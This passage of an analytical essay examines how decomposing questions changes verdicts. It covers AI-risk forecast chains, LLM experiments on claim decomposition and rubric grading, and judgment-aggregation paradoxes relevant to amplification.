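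Two of them concern the link between premises. A forecaster may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, or may overlook that the premises tend to be true together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, the fourth and fifth premises each have a 90% chance of coming true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each has a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% chance, and multiplying the two gives about 7%. But the chance that both come true is 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 17%. If the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the fifth premise should get 65% instead of 26%.

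The third possible cause is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If six premises should each be given 95%, the conclusion should get 74%, but a cautious person who gives each premise 80% ends up with 26%. The wiki entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* uses the example of a candidate who had a 75% chance of winning a party's nomination, according to prediction markets. That figure implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Readers who have learned to beware of overconfidence might find those two probabilities too high.

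This reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers estimates for likely premises, but it can also raise the product by inflating estimates for unlikely ones. The superforecasters' lowest estimate was 5%, for the premise that humanity loses power. If they were avoiding a more extreme figure there, their product is too high.

Nate Soares, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, thought it might be more natural to ask about separate routes to disaster than to list conditions that must all hold. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 49% chance that at least one leads to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates of each route compound in this form, just as small underestimates of each condition do in a chain. If each route really has a 10% chance, the correct total is 27%.

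Replying in a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that his method raised this worry. He didn't think the solution was to stop splitting claims, because he thought that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to go wrong for it to come true. As a first step, he had added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. This is a sensible way to find out whether the split matters, but if the versions give different answers, the forecaster still has to decide which one to believe.

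Discussion didn't resolve the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters either. He wrote that he had moved somewhat toward their view, but not heavily, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and their record on questions this far ahead was less proven. He had another reason for not deferring to them on the last premise, that the permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. This seemed to him largely a matter of ethics, and he gave it 95% where they gave it 40%. Using his figure in place of theirs raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5%. Two groups could therefore agree about everything that will happen by 2070 and still give answers that differ by a factor of more than two, because the last premise depends on how they value the outcome.

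## Experiments with language models in the human's place

Carlsmith restated his argument in other forms to check whether the split mattered. But few people will judge the same question many times, and those who do will remember their first answer. A language model keeps nothing from earlier runs unless someone puts it in the prompt, so experimenters can give it the same claim whole, in three pieces or in nine, and repeat this for thousands of claims. Models are also worth testing because amplification would give most of the pieces to them.

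Most of these experiments use claims that have already been checked, so they can show which split gives better answers. Rubrics, which developers use to grade and reward open-ended replies, usually have no answer key.

### Ought's programs for reading papers

EleutherAI, a group that studies and releases language models, gave an early demonstration of factored cognition with GPT-3. The model solved 66% of simple bracketed sums when the examples it was given showed every step, and 15% when they showed only the answer. With three levels of nesting, accuracy fell to 17% and under 2%, partly because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. A bracketed sum has only one natural order of steps, from the innermost brackets outward, so the test couldn't compare different ways of splitting a problem.

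Ought came closer when it was building Elicit. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started each task with a very simple program, compared its output with answers that people had prepared, looked for the step that failed, changed that step and tried again. They then tested the final program on questions they had set aside:

| Task | First program | Final program |
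|---|---|---|
| Did this medical trial use a placebo? (48 trials) | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? (20 trials) | 25% | 65% |
| How well did each group stick to its treatment? (135 groups) | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language technology (100 questions) | 38% | 69% |

Only the two placebo tasks were split in a new way. In the other two tasks, the gains came from choosing better paragraphs for the model to read and from showing it worked examples. The second row is also based on only 20 trials, so 25% and 65% are 5 and 13 trials.

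The first program for judging whether a trial used a placebo picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and answered from that alone. It got 14 trials wrong, all of which used a placebo that the chosen paragraph didn't clearly mention. Reppert and colleagues replaced it with two ways of splitting the question, meant to mirror their own reasoning. One listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any received a placebo. The other asked what each paragraph implied about a placebo and pooled the answers. The final program combined both.

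The developers inspected the runs and found that nearly all the improvement came from the paragraphs. Whenever the split by groups turned up a likely placebo group, the next question was whether participants could have told which group they were in. The model always answered that they might have, so this split ended with "unclear". The developers had included the question because a placebo that participants can recognise isn't really a placebo. The two splits therefore disagreed partly because one used a stricter definition of a placebo. The developers could tell which split to trust by checking against the prepared answers, on which a plain keyword search scored 94%, almost as high as the final program.

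Having the model reconsider its chosen paragraphs together before answering helped with one task and hurt two others. Accuracy rose from 55% to 60% in listing a paper's experiments, but fell from 78% to 70% in listing the groups and from 61% to 54% in judging how well those groups kept to treatment.

### One set of biographies, seven splits

Researchers have compared ways of splitting a judgment most directly in automated fact-checking. A program breaks a text into small claims, looks for evidence on each, judges them one at a time and combines the verdicts. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines a claim as an indivisible fact that someone can check without the surrounding text, but says the definition has long been disputed.

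Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the difficulty with a made-up sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. Suppose that the sentence's score is the share of its claims that are true:

- If the claims are "he was a French mathematician" and "he was a philosopher and food critic", both are false and the score is 0%.
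- If the program separates all four descriptions, two are true and the score is 50%.
- If it extracts only "he was a mathematician", the score is 100%.

Wanner and colleagues varied only the method of splitting the texts into claims. Twelve language models had each written biographies of the same 500 people, and a single model judged every claim against Wikipedia. FActScore is the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports. The last two columns give the scores of two of the twelve models.

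| Split | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| The same prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 34.9 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| Prompt based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
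| PredPatt, a grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The average ranges from 24.1 to 35.3, mostly because of PredPatt. The other six averages lie within 2.3 points of each other, even though the finest split produces more than twice as many claims as the coarsest. These two splits have the same average, but GPT-4 scores 3.7 points lower under the finest, while Alpaca 13B, a weaker model, scores 3.8 points higher.

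PredPatt also moves ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4 into first place. This is weak evidence against careful splitting, because PredPatt could use only words already in the sentence. It produced claims such as "Rights are civil", and about 14% of its claims didn't follow from the sentence they came from. ChatGPT still leads by 45.1 to 43.8 when those claims are discarded. Under the other six splits, GPT-4 stays first and ChatGPT second, and the changes in rank are mostly between models with similar scores.

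The examples in a prompt seem to have shaped the model's decomposition policy more than the instructions did. FActScore's prompt and Chen and colleagues' prompt contain different instructions but the same examples, and they produced very similar splits. The prompt based on Russell's logic uses the same example sentences, but Wanner and colleagues had split them more finely by hand, and it produced about ten more claims per biography. If that holds for people, the sample trees in a worker's briefing document may matter more than the advice around them, but this experiment shows the effect for only one model.

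Wanner and colleagues recommend the split that yields the most claims that follow from the text, because it makes errors easier to locate. That is a good reason to use it for finding errors, but less clearly a reason to trust the percentage score. The score counts every claim equally, so a fact split into five claims counts five times. People in the attribute-splitting experiments also gave more weight to whatever the form divided more finely, but here the extra weight comes from the scoring method rather than from people's judgments.

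### When splitting makes the verdicts worse

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, measured accuracy against existing human labels for claims and replies. They compared three of these kinds of split with no split, using different judging models. A claim counted as supported if the harmonic mean of its pieces' scores, an average that one low score pulls down sharply, was above 0.5. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported items, so guessing gets 50%.

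| Items and judge | No split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT replies, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT replies, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the FActScore split was the best of the four options with one judge and the worst with the other. Every split lowered MiniCheck's score there by 3 to 9 points. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because AlignScore was barely better than guessing and two points is only about four of the 184 ChatGPT replies.

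Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A(whole) be a judge's accuracy on the undivided claim and A(piece) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. Looking for evidence goes wrong with some probability e. After splitting, there are more searches and the split itself may be faulty, so the total chance of error rises to E. Splitting then helps if

A(piece) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

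Suppose, with invented numbers, that e is 5% and E is 20%. A weak judge who gets 60% of whole claims and 85% of pieces right improves from 57% to 68% when claims are split. A strong judge who gets 90% of whole claims and 95% of pieces right drops from 86% to 76%.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was told to split inputs of one to nine sentences, built from Bing Chat's replies, into an exact number of pieces. For single sentences, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell steadily from 0.94 with no split to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence inputs, it rose from 0.62 with no split to 0.73 with six pieces, and was back at 0.62 with nine.

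The prompts also failed in different ways. Given a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, the FActScore prompt produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the performance is a factor in. VeriScore's prompt, which is designed to extract verifiable claims, left out the sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

Hu and colleagues partly fixed these mistakes by asking a model to find the errors in each split and revise it. On the ChatGPT replies, with GPT-4o-mini judging, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with the FActScore split and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore, which narrowed the gap from 9.4 points to 1.3. On Bing Chat's replies, the FActScore split went from four points behind to slightly ahead, but on a set of political claims the gap hardly changed.

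This is some of the better evidence that care makes different ways of splitting a question give more similar results, though it concerns accuracy, not agreement. As with Ought's two depths, similar totals can come from different verdicts on individual questions. Two procedures that are right about 68% and 67% of the time might disagree on anywhere from 1% to 65% of yes-or-no questions.

### What each judge gets to see

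Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each piece of a claim, so changing the split also changed the evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) kept the split fixed and varied the evidence. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 subclaims. Three doctoral students judged the subclaims and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their verdicts. A model then judged the original rumours with either the chosen sentences after each subclaim or all the evidence for the whole rumour repeated after every subclaim.

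Splitting significantly improved the verdicts only with the matched sentences. Repeating all the evidence did not help and often made the verdicts worse, and tests on two other collections of claims gave similar results. Ought's film-review judges had the opposite problem of seeing too little of the text. In the Twitter study, people who had read the articles supplied the matched sentences, whereas workers in a tree would have to find them themselves. Akhter and colleagues also found that a subclaim judge who abstains when unsure harms higher-level judgments less than one who gives a confident wrong answer.

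Subquestions can also help a model find evidence. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tests this on questions that take several steps to answer, with the same model scoring about 10,000 paragraphs each time. When the model worked from the original question, a paragraph supporting a later step scored higher than one that didn't 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When it worked from the right subquestion, this rose to 84%. Subquestions written by an ordinary language model achieved about a third of the possible gain.

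Splitting may not help a judge that already has the relevant document and reads it well. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised fact-checkers, while costing two to four times as much. It combined the pieces by the weakest-link rule.

The newest result is more favourable to splitting. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tests programs that check the factual premises of comments in scientific peer reviews. Several cheap models did little better than chance on whole comments, but when they judged separate premises they came within a point of GPT-5.5's performance on whole comments. With one of these models as the judge, results were not meaningfully worse than GPT-5.5's whichever of three language models did the splitting. The MiniCheck model was again the exception, and did worse with the split because it rejected many correct premises.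 So which model did the splitting mattered less here than how well the pieces suited the judge.

*VetScore* (2026) also suggests that errors in splitting can have little effect on overall scores. Its researchers checked how a program had split 120 passages of veterinary advice and found faults in 11. They corrected those by hand and reran the rest of the program. The scores of the 11 passages changed by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. But the corrections only fixed errors within one method of splitting, and a different method might have changed the scores more.

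Other recent work suggests that no fixed level of detail suits every claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that a form with six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments too vague to check, a problem that a list of varying length avoids. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), some multipart claims stayed whole, and the judge accepted them on evidence for only one part. The order of work also matters a little. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored three points higher when it rewrote sentences to make sense alone before splitting them than when it did both at once.

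*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a policy to decide whether to split each subclaim further. The reward is based on the performance of the model that verifies the subclaims, so the policy is fitted to that particular judge.

Nearly all of this is evidence about models. People supplied the labels and, in the Twitter study, the matched evidence, but they rarely did the splitting. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), however, human annotators and ChatGPT both split the same 277 sentences. They produced different numbers of claims for 66 sentences (24%), and ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those. For the remaining sentences, the claims were worded very similarly. So people and models often split simple factual sentences alike, but they may not do so for questions where the splitter has to decide what matters.

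### Rubrics that grade and reward replies

When someone asks a chatbot whether to have eye surgery, graders can't judge the reply by checking it against a Wikipedia page. Developers increasingly deal with this by writing a *rubric*, a list of separate criteria for one request. Grading with a rubric is factored evaluation with a tree one level deep. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses criteria written by doctors to grade models' replies about health. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to reward a model during training, so the total score directly determined which replies the model learned to give.

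The usual score is a weighted sum. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) writes it as

score(reply) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

where g is 1 if a judging model finds that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. The reply with the higher score wins. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the same sum with weights that add up to 1, either to rank replies or as a reward.

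People can write the criteria and weights, as doctors did for HealthBench, but a model then applies them. The technical studies of rubrics are therefore mostly about how models' verdicts are turned into a number, and they provide little evidence about how a person would judge the same pieces.

### Two rubrics, two winners

Suppose the taxi driver asks about surgery and gets two replies. Reply A compares the cost of surgery and glasses over ten years and tells her how many days off work she would need, but says only that complications are uncommon. Reply B describes haloes and what they would mean for someone who drives at night, but says nothing about money or time. Both tell her to have an eye examination first.

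A consumer adviser writes one rubric and an eye surgeon writes another. Each has four criteria, and each criterion is worth 0.25.

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's rubric** | | |
| Compares the costs over ten years | 0.25 | 0 |
| Says how much time off work she needs | 0.25 | 0 |
| Explains the side effects that matter most to her | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recommends an eye examination | 0.25 | 0.25 |
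| *Total* | *0.75* | *0.50* |
| **Surgeon's rubric** | | |
| Covers cost and time off work | 0.25 | 0 |
| Describes haloes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Explains how haloes would affect night driving | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recommends an eye examination | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Total* | *0.50* | *0.75* |

Reply A wins under the adviser's rubric and Reply B wins under the surgeon's, although the adviser and the surgeon agree about everything in both replies and their rubrics cover the same three topics. The rubrics differ because the adviser split money and time into two criteria, while the surgeon split side effects. Reply A wins whenever the total weight on money and time (m) is greater than the total weight on side effects (r). The adviser's rubric has m = 0.50 and r = 0.25, and the surgeon's has m = 0.25 and r = 0.50.

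The rubric writers could agree on m and r before writing any criteria. Then dividing a topic more finely wouldn't give it more weight, and the rubrics would at least no longer differ by accident, though the writers would still have to choose m and r.

This example is a little unfair to rubrics, because a third reply that covered everything would get full marks under both. Training might produce that reply, and the disagreement about A and B would then matter much less. It matters more when a reply has to give something up, such as when the user wants two sentences or a straight recommendation.

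### The same rubric with different totals

Even with one rubric and one judge, the ranking of replies can depend on how the judge's answers are converted to numbers. Many systems use the judging model's probability that a criterion is met instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can then have unequal effects, even if the judge correctly tells good replies from bad on each one. This is because the judge's scores for replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't may differ more on some criteria than on others.

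The adviser's rubric can illustrate this with invented probabilities:

| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Time off work | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side effects | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Eye examination | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *Sum* | *2.2* | *2.6* |

If every probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, Reply A still meets three criteria and Reply B meets two, so A wins. But B has the higher sum of probabilities. The judge is more confident about side effects than about the other topics, so side effects count for more in the sum, although nobody decided that they should.

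*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) addresses a related problem. Under some automatic criteria, a reply with one mistake and a reply with ten can both score above 0.9, so the criterion hardly affects which reply wins. The paper rescales the scores on each criterion within the group of replies being compared before adding them up. Rescaling each criterion in the table to run from 0 to 1 would make Reply A win again. But it would also turn a trivial difference, such as 0.91 against 0.90, into the largest possible one, and a reply's score would depend on which other replies were in the group.

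*Judging the Judges* (2026) has two models each read the entire rubric and give the reply a single rating from 1 to 5, instead of adding up separate scores. The more confident model's rating counts for more. This leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the models, which avoids the imbalance between separate scores but hides the weights that the rubric's author may have thought about carefully.

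*Rethinking Rubric Generation* points out that a rubric's author can rewrite a penalty as a positive criterion without changing how replies are ranked. For example, taking away w points when a reply is alarmist gives the same ranking as adding w points when it isn't, because the two scores always differ by w. This is true as long as the judge's answers to "is it alarmist?" and "does it avoid being alarmist?" are exact opposites. Idson and colleagues found that people don't always answer this consistently, so a developer would need to check whether the judging model does.

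The last choice is how far to trust each verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that rubric systems typically give every criterion the same weight, as if the judge were equally reliable on all of them. This may not be true of all the systems it criticizes, since *Judging the Judges* describes Gunjal and colleagues' criteria as weighted. Judges are much more reliable on format and length than on tone or helpfulness. Giving the reliable criteria more weight would make the totals steadier, but it could train a model to put the length of its reply to the taxi driver ahead of whether the reply helps her.

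## How the combination rule changes the verdict

The consumer adviser and the eye surgeon agreed about everything in the two replies to the taxi driver, but their rubrics produced different winners because the weights differed. When judges disagree, the verdict can flip even if nobody assigns weights and every judge is consistent.

### Three judges and a contract

Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

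| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

Each judge applies the law correctly. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one. If it votes on the two premises and derives the verdict from the results, both premises pass by two to one and he is found liable. This is called the *doctrinal paradox*. It arises because a different majority supports each premise, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

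In a second example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss.

| | Serious danger? | Guard works? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
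| *Majority* | *yes* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

All three workers oppose giving up the rise, but a vote on the premises approves it. It is strange for a group to adopt a plan that every member opposes, but the result isn't obviously a mistake. Each worker objects because of a single doubt that the other two think is unfounded. If two workers out of three are usually right about such things, the premise vote may be the better guide.

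The paradox needn't be rare. If three judges form their views independently, and each is equally likely to hold any of the four possible views on two premises, both premises win a majority in 16 of the 64 possible cases. In 6 of those 16, a majority rejects the conclusion.

### What List and Pettit proved

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules has the same problem. In their theorem, a group of at least two people judges P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q", possibly among other propositions. Each member's judgments are complete (for each proposition, she accepts it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she also accepts whatever follows from them, if it is on the list). The rule has to meet three conditions:

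- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of such members.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if members swap their sets of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

No rule that meets all three always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

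The court's pattern of votes proves this for three people. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each. An anonymous and systematic rule depends only on the number of supporters, so it has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group believes P and Q separately but denies that both are true. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P. List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd groups by adding pairs of people with opposite views. For even groups, they use a tie between "P and Q" and its negation, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

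A group can escape by giving up one of the requirements:

| What it gives up | What it does instead | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on members' views converging | They may not converge |
| Anonymity | Gives one person, or a few, the final say | The other members may not count |
| Systematicity | Votes on some propositions and derives the rest | Someone has to choose which |
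| Completeness | Accepts only what a large majority supports | Many questions stay open |
| Consistency | Accepts every majority view and all that follows | It contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | Accepts majority views but not what follows | It denies the consequences of its own views |

List and Pettit consider only the first four workable. The first can succeed without complete agreement if members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition. A panel whose members differ only in how cautious they are might line up this way.

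The fourth route requires a high threshold. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, List and Pettit require support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts them all, and the accepted list is consistent. The court has three propositions and three judges, so it would need unanimity and would decide none of them.

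A claim tree takes the third route and derives its verdict from the steps. List and Pettit point out that "no independent mark of priority" identifies the right premises. Someone may find it easier to judge a compound claim directly and use that judgment to decide which of its parts to believe.

### One committee, three results

In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) show how much the choice of premises matters. They adapt a 1991 debate about moving Germany's parliament and government from Bonn to Berlin. Each institution has to be in one of the two cities, and an imagined committee of three must decide whether both should move.

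| | Parliament moves | Government moves | Both in the same city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

The answers to any two of these questions determine the third, so the committee could use any two as its premises. If it votes on the first two, both institutions move; if it votes on the first and third, only parliament moves; and if it votes on the second and third, only the government moves. The results differ even though the members' views are the same in each case. The third question is realistic, since the real parliament considered a motion against separating the two institutions.

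Cariani and colleagues call a rule *translation invariant* if its verdict stays the same when a group swaps one set of basic propositions for an equivalent one. They prove that, when there are at least two more possible complete views than voters, a rule has this property if and only if it meets two conditions. It must always adopt one voter's entire set of views, and the choice of that voter must depend only on which voters agree with each other about everything.

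To see why, suppose that a rule picks a view w that nobody holds. By assumption, there is another view x that nobody holds. Translate the problem so that w and x swap and everything else stays the same. The voters' views are unchanged, so the rule picks w again, but invariance requires it to pick x.

The most natural rule of this kind adopts the most common complete view and breaks ties in favour of a particular voter. When everyone holds a different view, that voter's view wins, so the rule isn't anonymous. Cariani and colleagues show that, under the same proviso, no translation-invariant rule is anonymous. They also show that any such rule is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting. The Bonn committee falls just outside the theorem, which requires at least five possible views when there are three voters. The committee has only four, so an invariant rule could also pick the one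 view no member holds, that both institutions should stay in Bonn.

If the group may remain undecided, it can return all the tied views and treat its members equally. But the Bonn committee would then get back only its members' three views.

### Choosing what people vote on

Whoever picks the questions has a lot of power over the result. Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation*, imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps. D stands for "we can afford a budget deficit" and E for "spending on education should rise".

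| | D | E | If D, then E | E if and only if D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Camp 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| Camp 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* |

If the cabinet votes on D and E, it rejects more spending (E). A minister who wants more spending can instead call votes on D and "if D, then E". Both pass, and together they imply E. This pair wouldn't always settle E, since a cabinet that rejected D could accept the conditional and leave E undecided. But votes on D and "E if and only if D" settle exactly the same propositions as votes on D and E, and they also reverse the result. Dietrich calls a swap like this *logical agenda manipulation*.

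He shows that such a swap can't work if the group's verdict on each complete description of the situation depends only on who accepts that description. He then proves that, with at least two propositions that aren't trivially related, a rule that meets this condition must be a dictatorship if it handles any combination of rational members, always gives a complete and consistent result, and doesn't give the same result whatever the members think.

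Merging questions can change a verdict too. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls this a bundling attack. Suppose the workers in the pay example vote on "the danger is serious and the guard would work" as one question. Only Worker 3 says yes, so the group rejects this premise and keeps its pay rise.

In a later paper, *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) asks when a group of at least three people is immune to manipulation of its agenda (the list of questions it decides). The strongest requirement is that any two permitted agendas that settle a proposition must settle it the same way. He shows that, for any agenda with more than one issue, the combination rule must then be a dictatorship or always give the same answer regardless of the members' judgments.

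He also considers a weaker set of conditions. They protect only verdicts on propositions that are themselves on the agenda and verdicts that every member supports, and they require the group to adopt any set of judgments that all its members share. Even these conditions lead to dictatorship unless the agenda has at most two issues or is *nested*, meaning that each proposition implies the next. "Prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and "by at most 3%" form a nested agenda. Majority voting gives consistent judgments there because it matches the answers of the member with the middle estimate. A tree about how many patients get haloes could use questions like these, but most interesting questions don't reduce to points on one scale.

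### The arithmetic of adding steps

Under the weakest-link rule, a claim fails if judges reject any step in its argument, so the verdict depends on how many steps the author uses. If judges wrongly reject each sound step with probability 0.1, independently of the others, a true claim with n sound steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one step, 34% for four and 65% for ten. Splitting a sound argument more finely can therefore cause it to be rejected, even if judges are just as accurate on the smaller steps.

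A lower threshold can compensate, but it also lets more bad steps through. To keep the failure rate at 10%, judges can wrongly reject no more than 2.6% of the steps in a four-step tree and about 1% in a ten-step tree.

Suppose judges rate sound steps at 70% on average and bad steps at 40%, and both kinds of rating follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that a false claim has exactly one bad step and that errors are independent.

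| Steps | Threshold | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 51% | 10% | 24% |
| 4 | about 51% | 34% | 17% |
| 10 | about 51% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | about 41% | 10% | 44% |
| 10 | about 35% | 10% | 57% |

With the threshold fixed, adding steps makes the tree accept fewer false claims, but only because judges have more sound steps to reject by mistake, not because they get better at spotting the flaw. Lowering the threshold removes those mistakes, but a ten-step tree then accepts the false claim more than half the time. Ought also ended up with a much lower threshold for its deeper trees, although it switched to a stricter percentile at the same time.

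Splitting can still help if it makes flaws easier to see. The gap between the average ratings of sound and bad steps would have to grow from 30 points to about 44 for a ten-step tree to match the error rates in the first row. Extra judges can also help. If three judges whose errors are independent rate each step and the tree uses their average, the spread of the ratings falls from 15 points to about 9. With the threshold reset so that true claims still fail 10% of the time, a ten-step tree then accepts about 11% of false claims instead of 57%.

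Errors can also be correlated across steps, which makes the number of steps matter less. Suppose one person judges the whole tree, and the only source of error is her mood, which shifts every rating by the same amount. At a threshold of 51%, the tree rejects 10% of true claims and accepts 24% of false ones, however many steps it has. Partial correlation has an intermediate effect. Suppose one tree in five goes to harsh judges who wrongly reject 42% of sound steps, while the other judges wrongly reject 2%. The average error rate on sound steps is still 10%, but a ten-step tree for a true claim fails about 35% of the time, compared with 65% if errors were independent.

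In amplification, copies of one model may do most of the judging. These copies are likely to share blind spots, so asking more of them about a step may help less than it would if their errors were independent. Shared leniency or harshness would make long trees less likely to reject true claims, but a developer would have to measure how strongly the errors were correlated before choosing a threshold.

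### When nobody votes on the whole

Judges on a court can notice the paradox because they have all read the case and can all vote on liability. In amplification, the worker who assesses the contract may never hear about the breach. The tree has to derive its answer from the premises, so it won't reject a conclusion while accepting premises that entail it. But if the workers disagree, the answer also won't show that most of them would have rejected the conclusion.

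*Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) gives an argument for judging issues separately that fits this arrangement. When people decide issues at different meetings or through different representatives, it may be unreasonable to make the result on one issue depend on votes on another. The paper also gives the objection that judging issues separately ignores people's reasons for their opinions on complex issues, and so loses information that a good verdict needs.

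In the pay example, suppose each of the three questions in a tree goes to a different worker, and the plan to give up the rise is approved only if all three say yes. Two of the six ways to assign the questions lead to approval, even though every worker opposes the plan. The result can therefore depend on which worker gets which question.

Passing probabilities up the tree instead of yes-or-no answers can cause the same problem as multiplying the superforecasters' medians. If each court judge's "yes" counts as 100% and each "no" as 0%, the average is 67% for a contract and 67% for a breach. Multiplying these gives 44%, but the judges' average for liability is 33%. To get 33%, the court would have to average the judges' probabilities of a breach *given* a contract, with more weight on judges who are surer there was a contract. That weighted average is 50%, and multiplying it by the 67% for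 a contract gives 33%. This isn't possible in a tree where one worker answers the contract question and another answers the breach question.

The theorems don't apply directly to amplification, because they assume that every member has a complete and consistent set of views, and a worker who has read 400 characters doesn't. The lack of such a set doesn't make amplification safer, since it also rules out Cariani and colleagues' solution of adopting one person's entire set of views. The most relevant results are the examples of Cariani and colleagues and of Dietrich, in which a group answers equivalent questions honestly and gets opposite verdicts. They show that this can happen, but not how often it would in real trees.

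The problem can also arise in HCH, even though every worker is a copy of one person. Copies who have seen different pieces may disagree, as Ought's judges and experts did, and copies who have seen the same pieces may disagree if their answers are partly random.

*Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) studies a weaker requirement, which a tree could reasonably aim for. If an agenda consists of several independent parts, the group should be able to judge each part separately and combine the results without changing the outcome. Only some of the known rules meet this requirement. It covers unrelated questions, such as how much surgery costs and how often it causes haloes. It doesn't cover whether haloes matter more than savings, because that question is related to both of the others.

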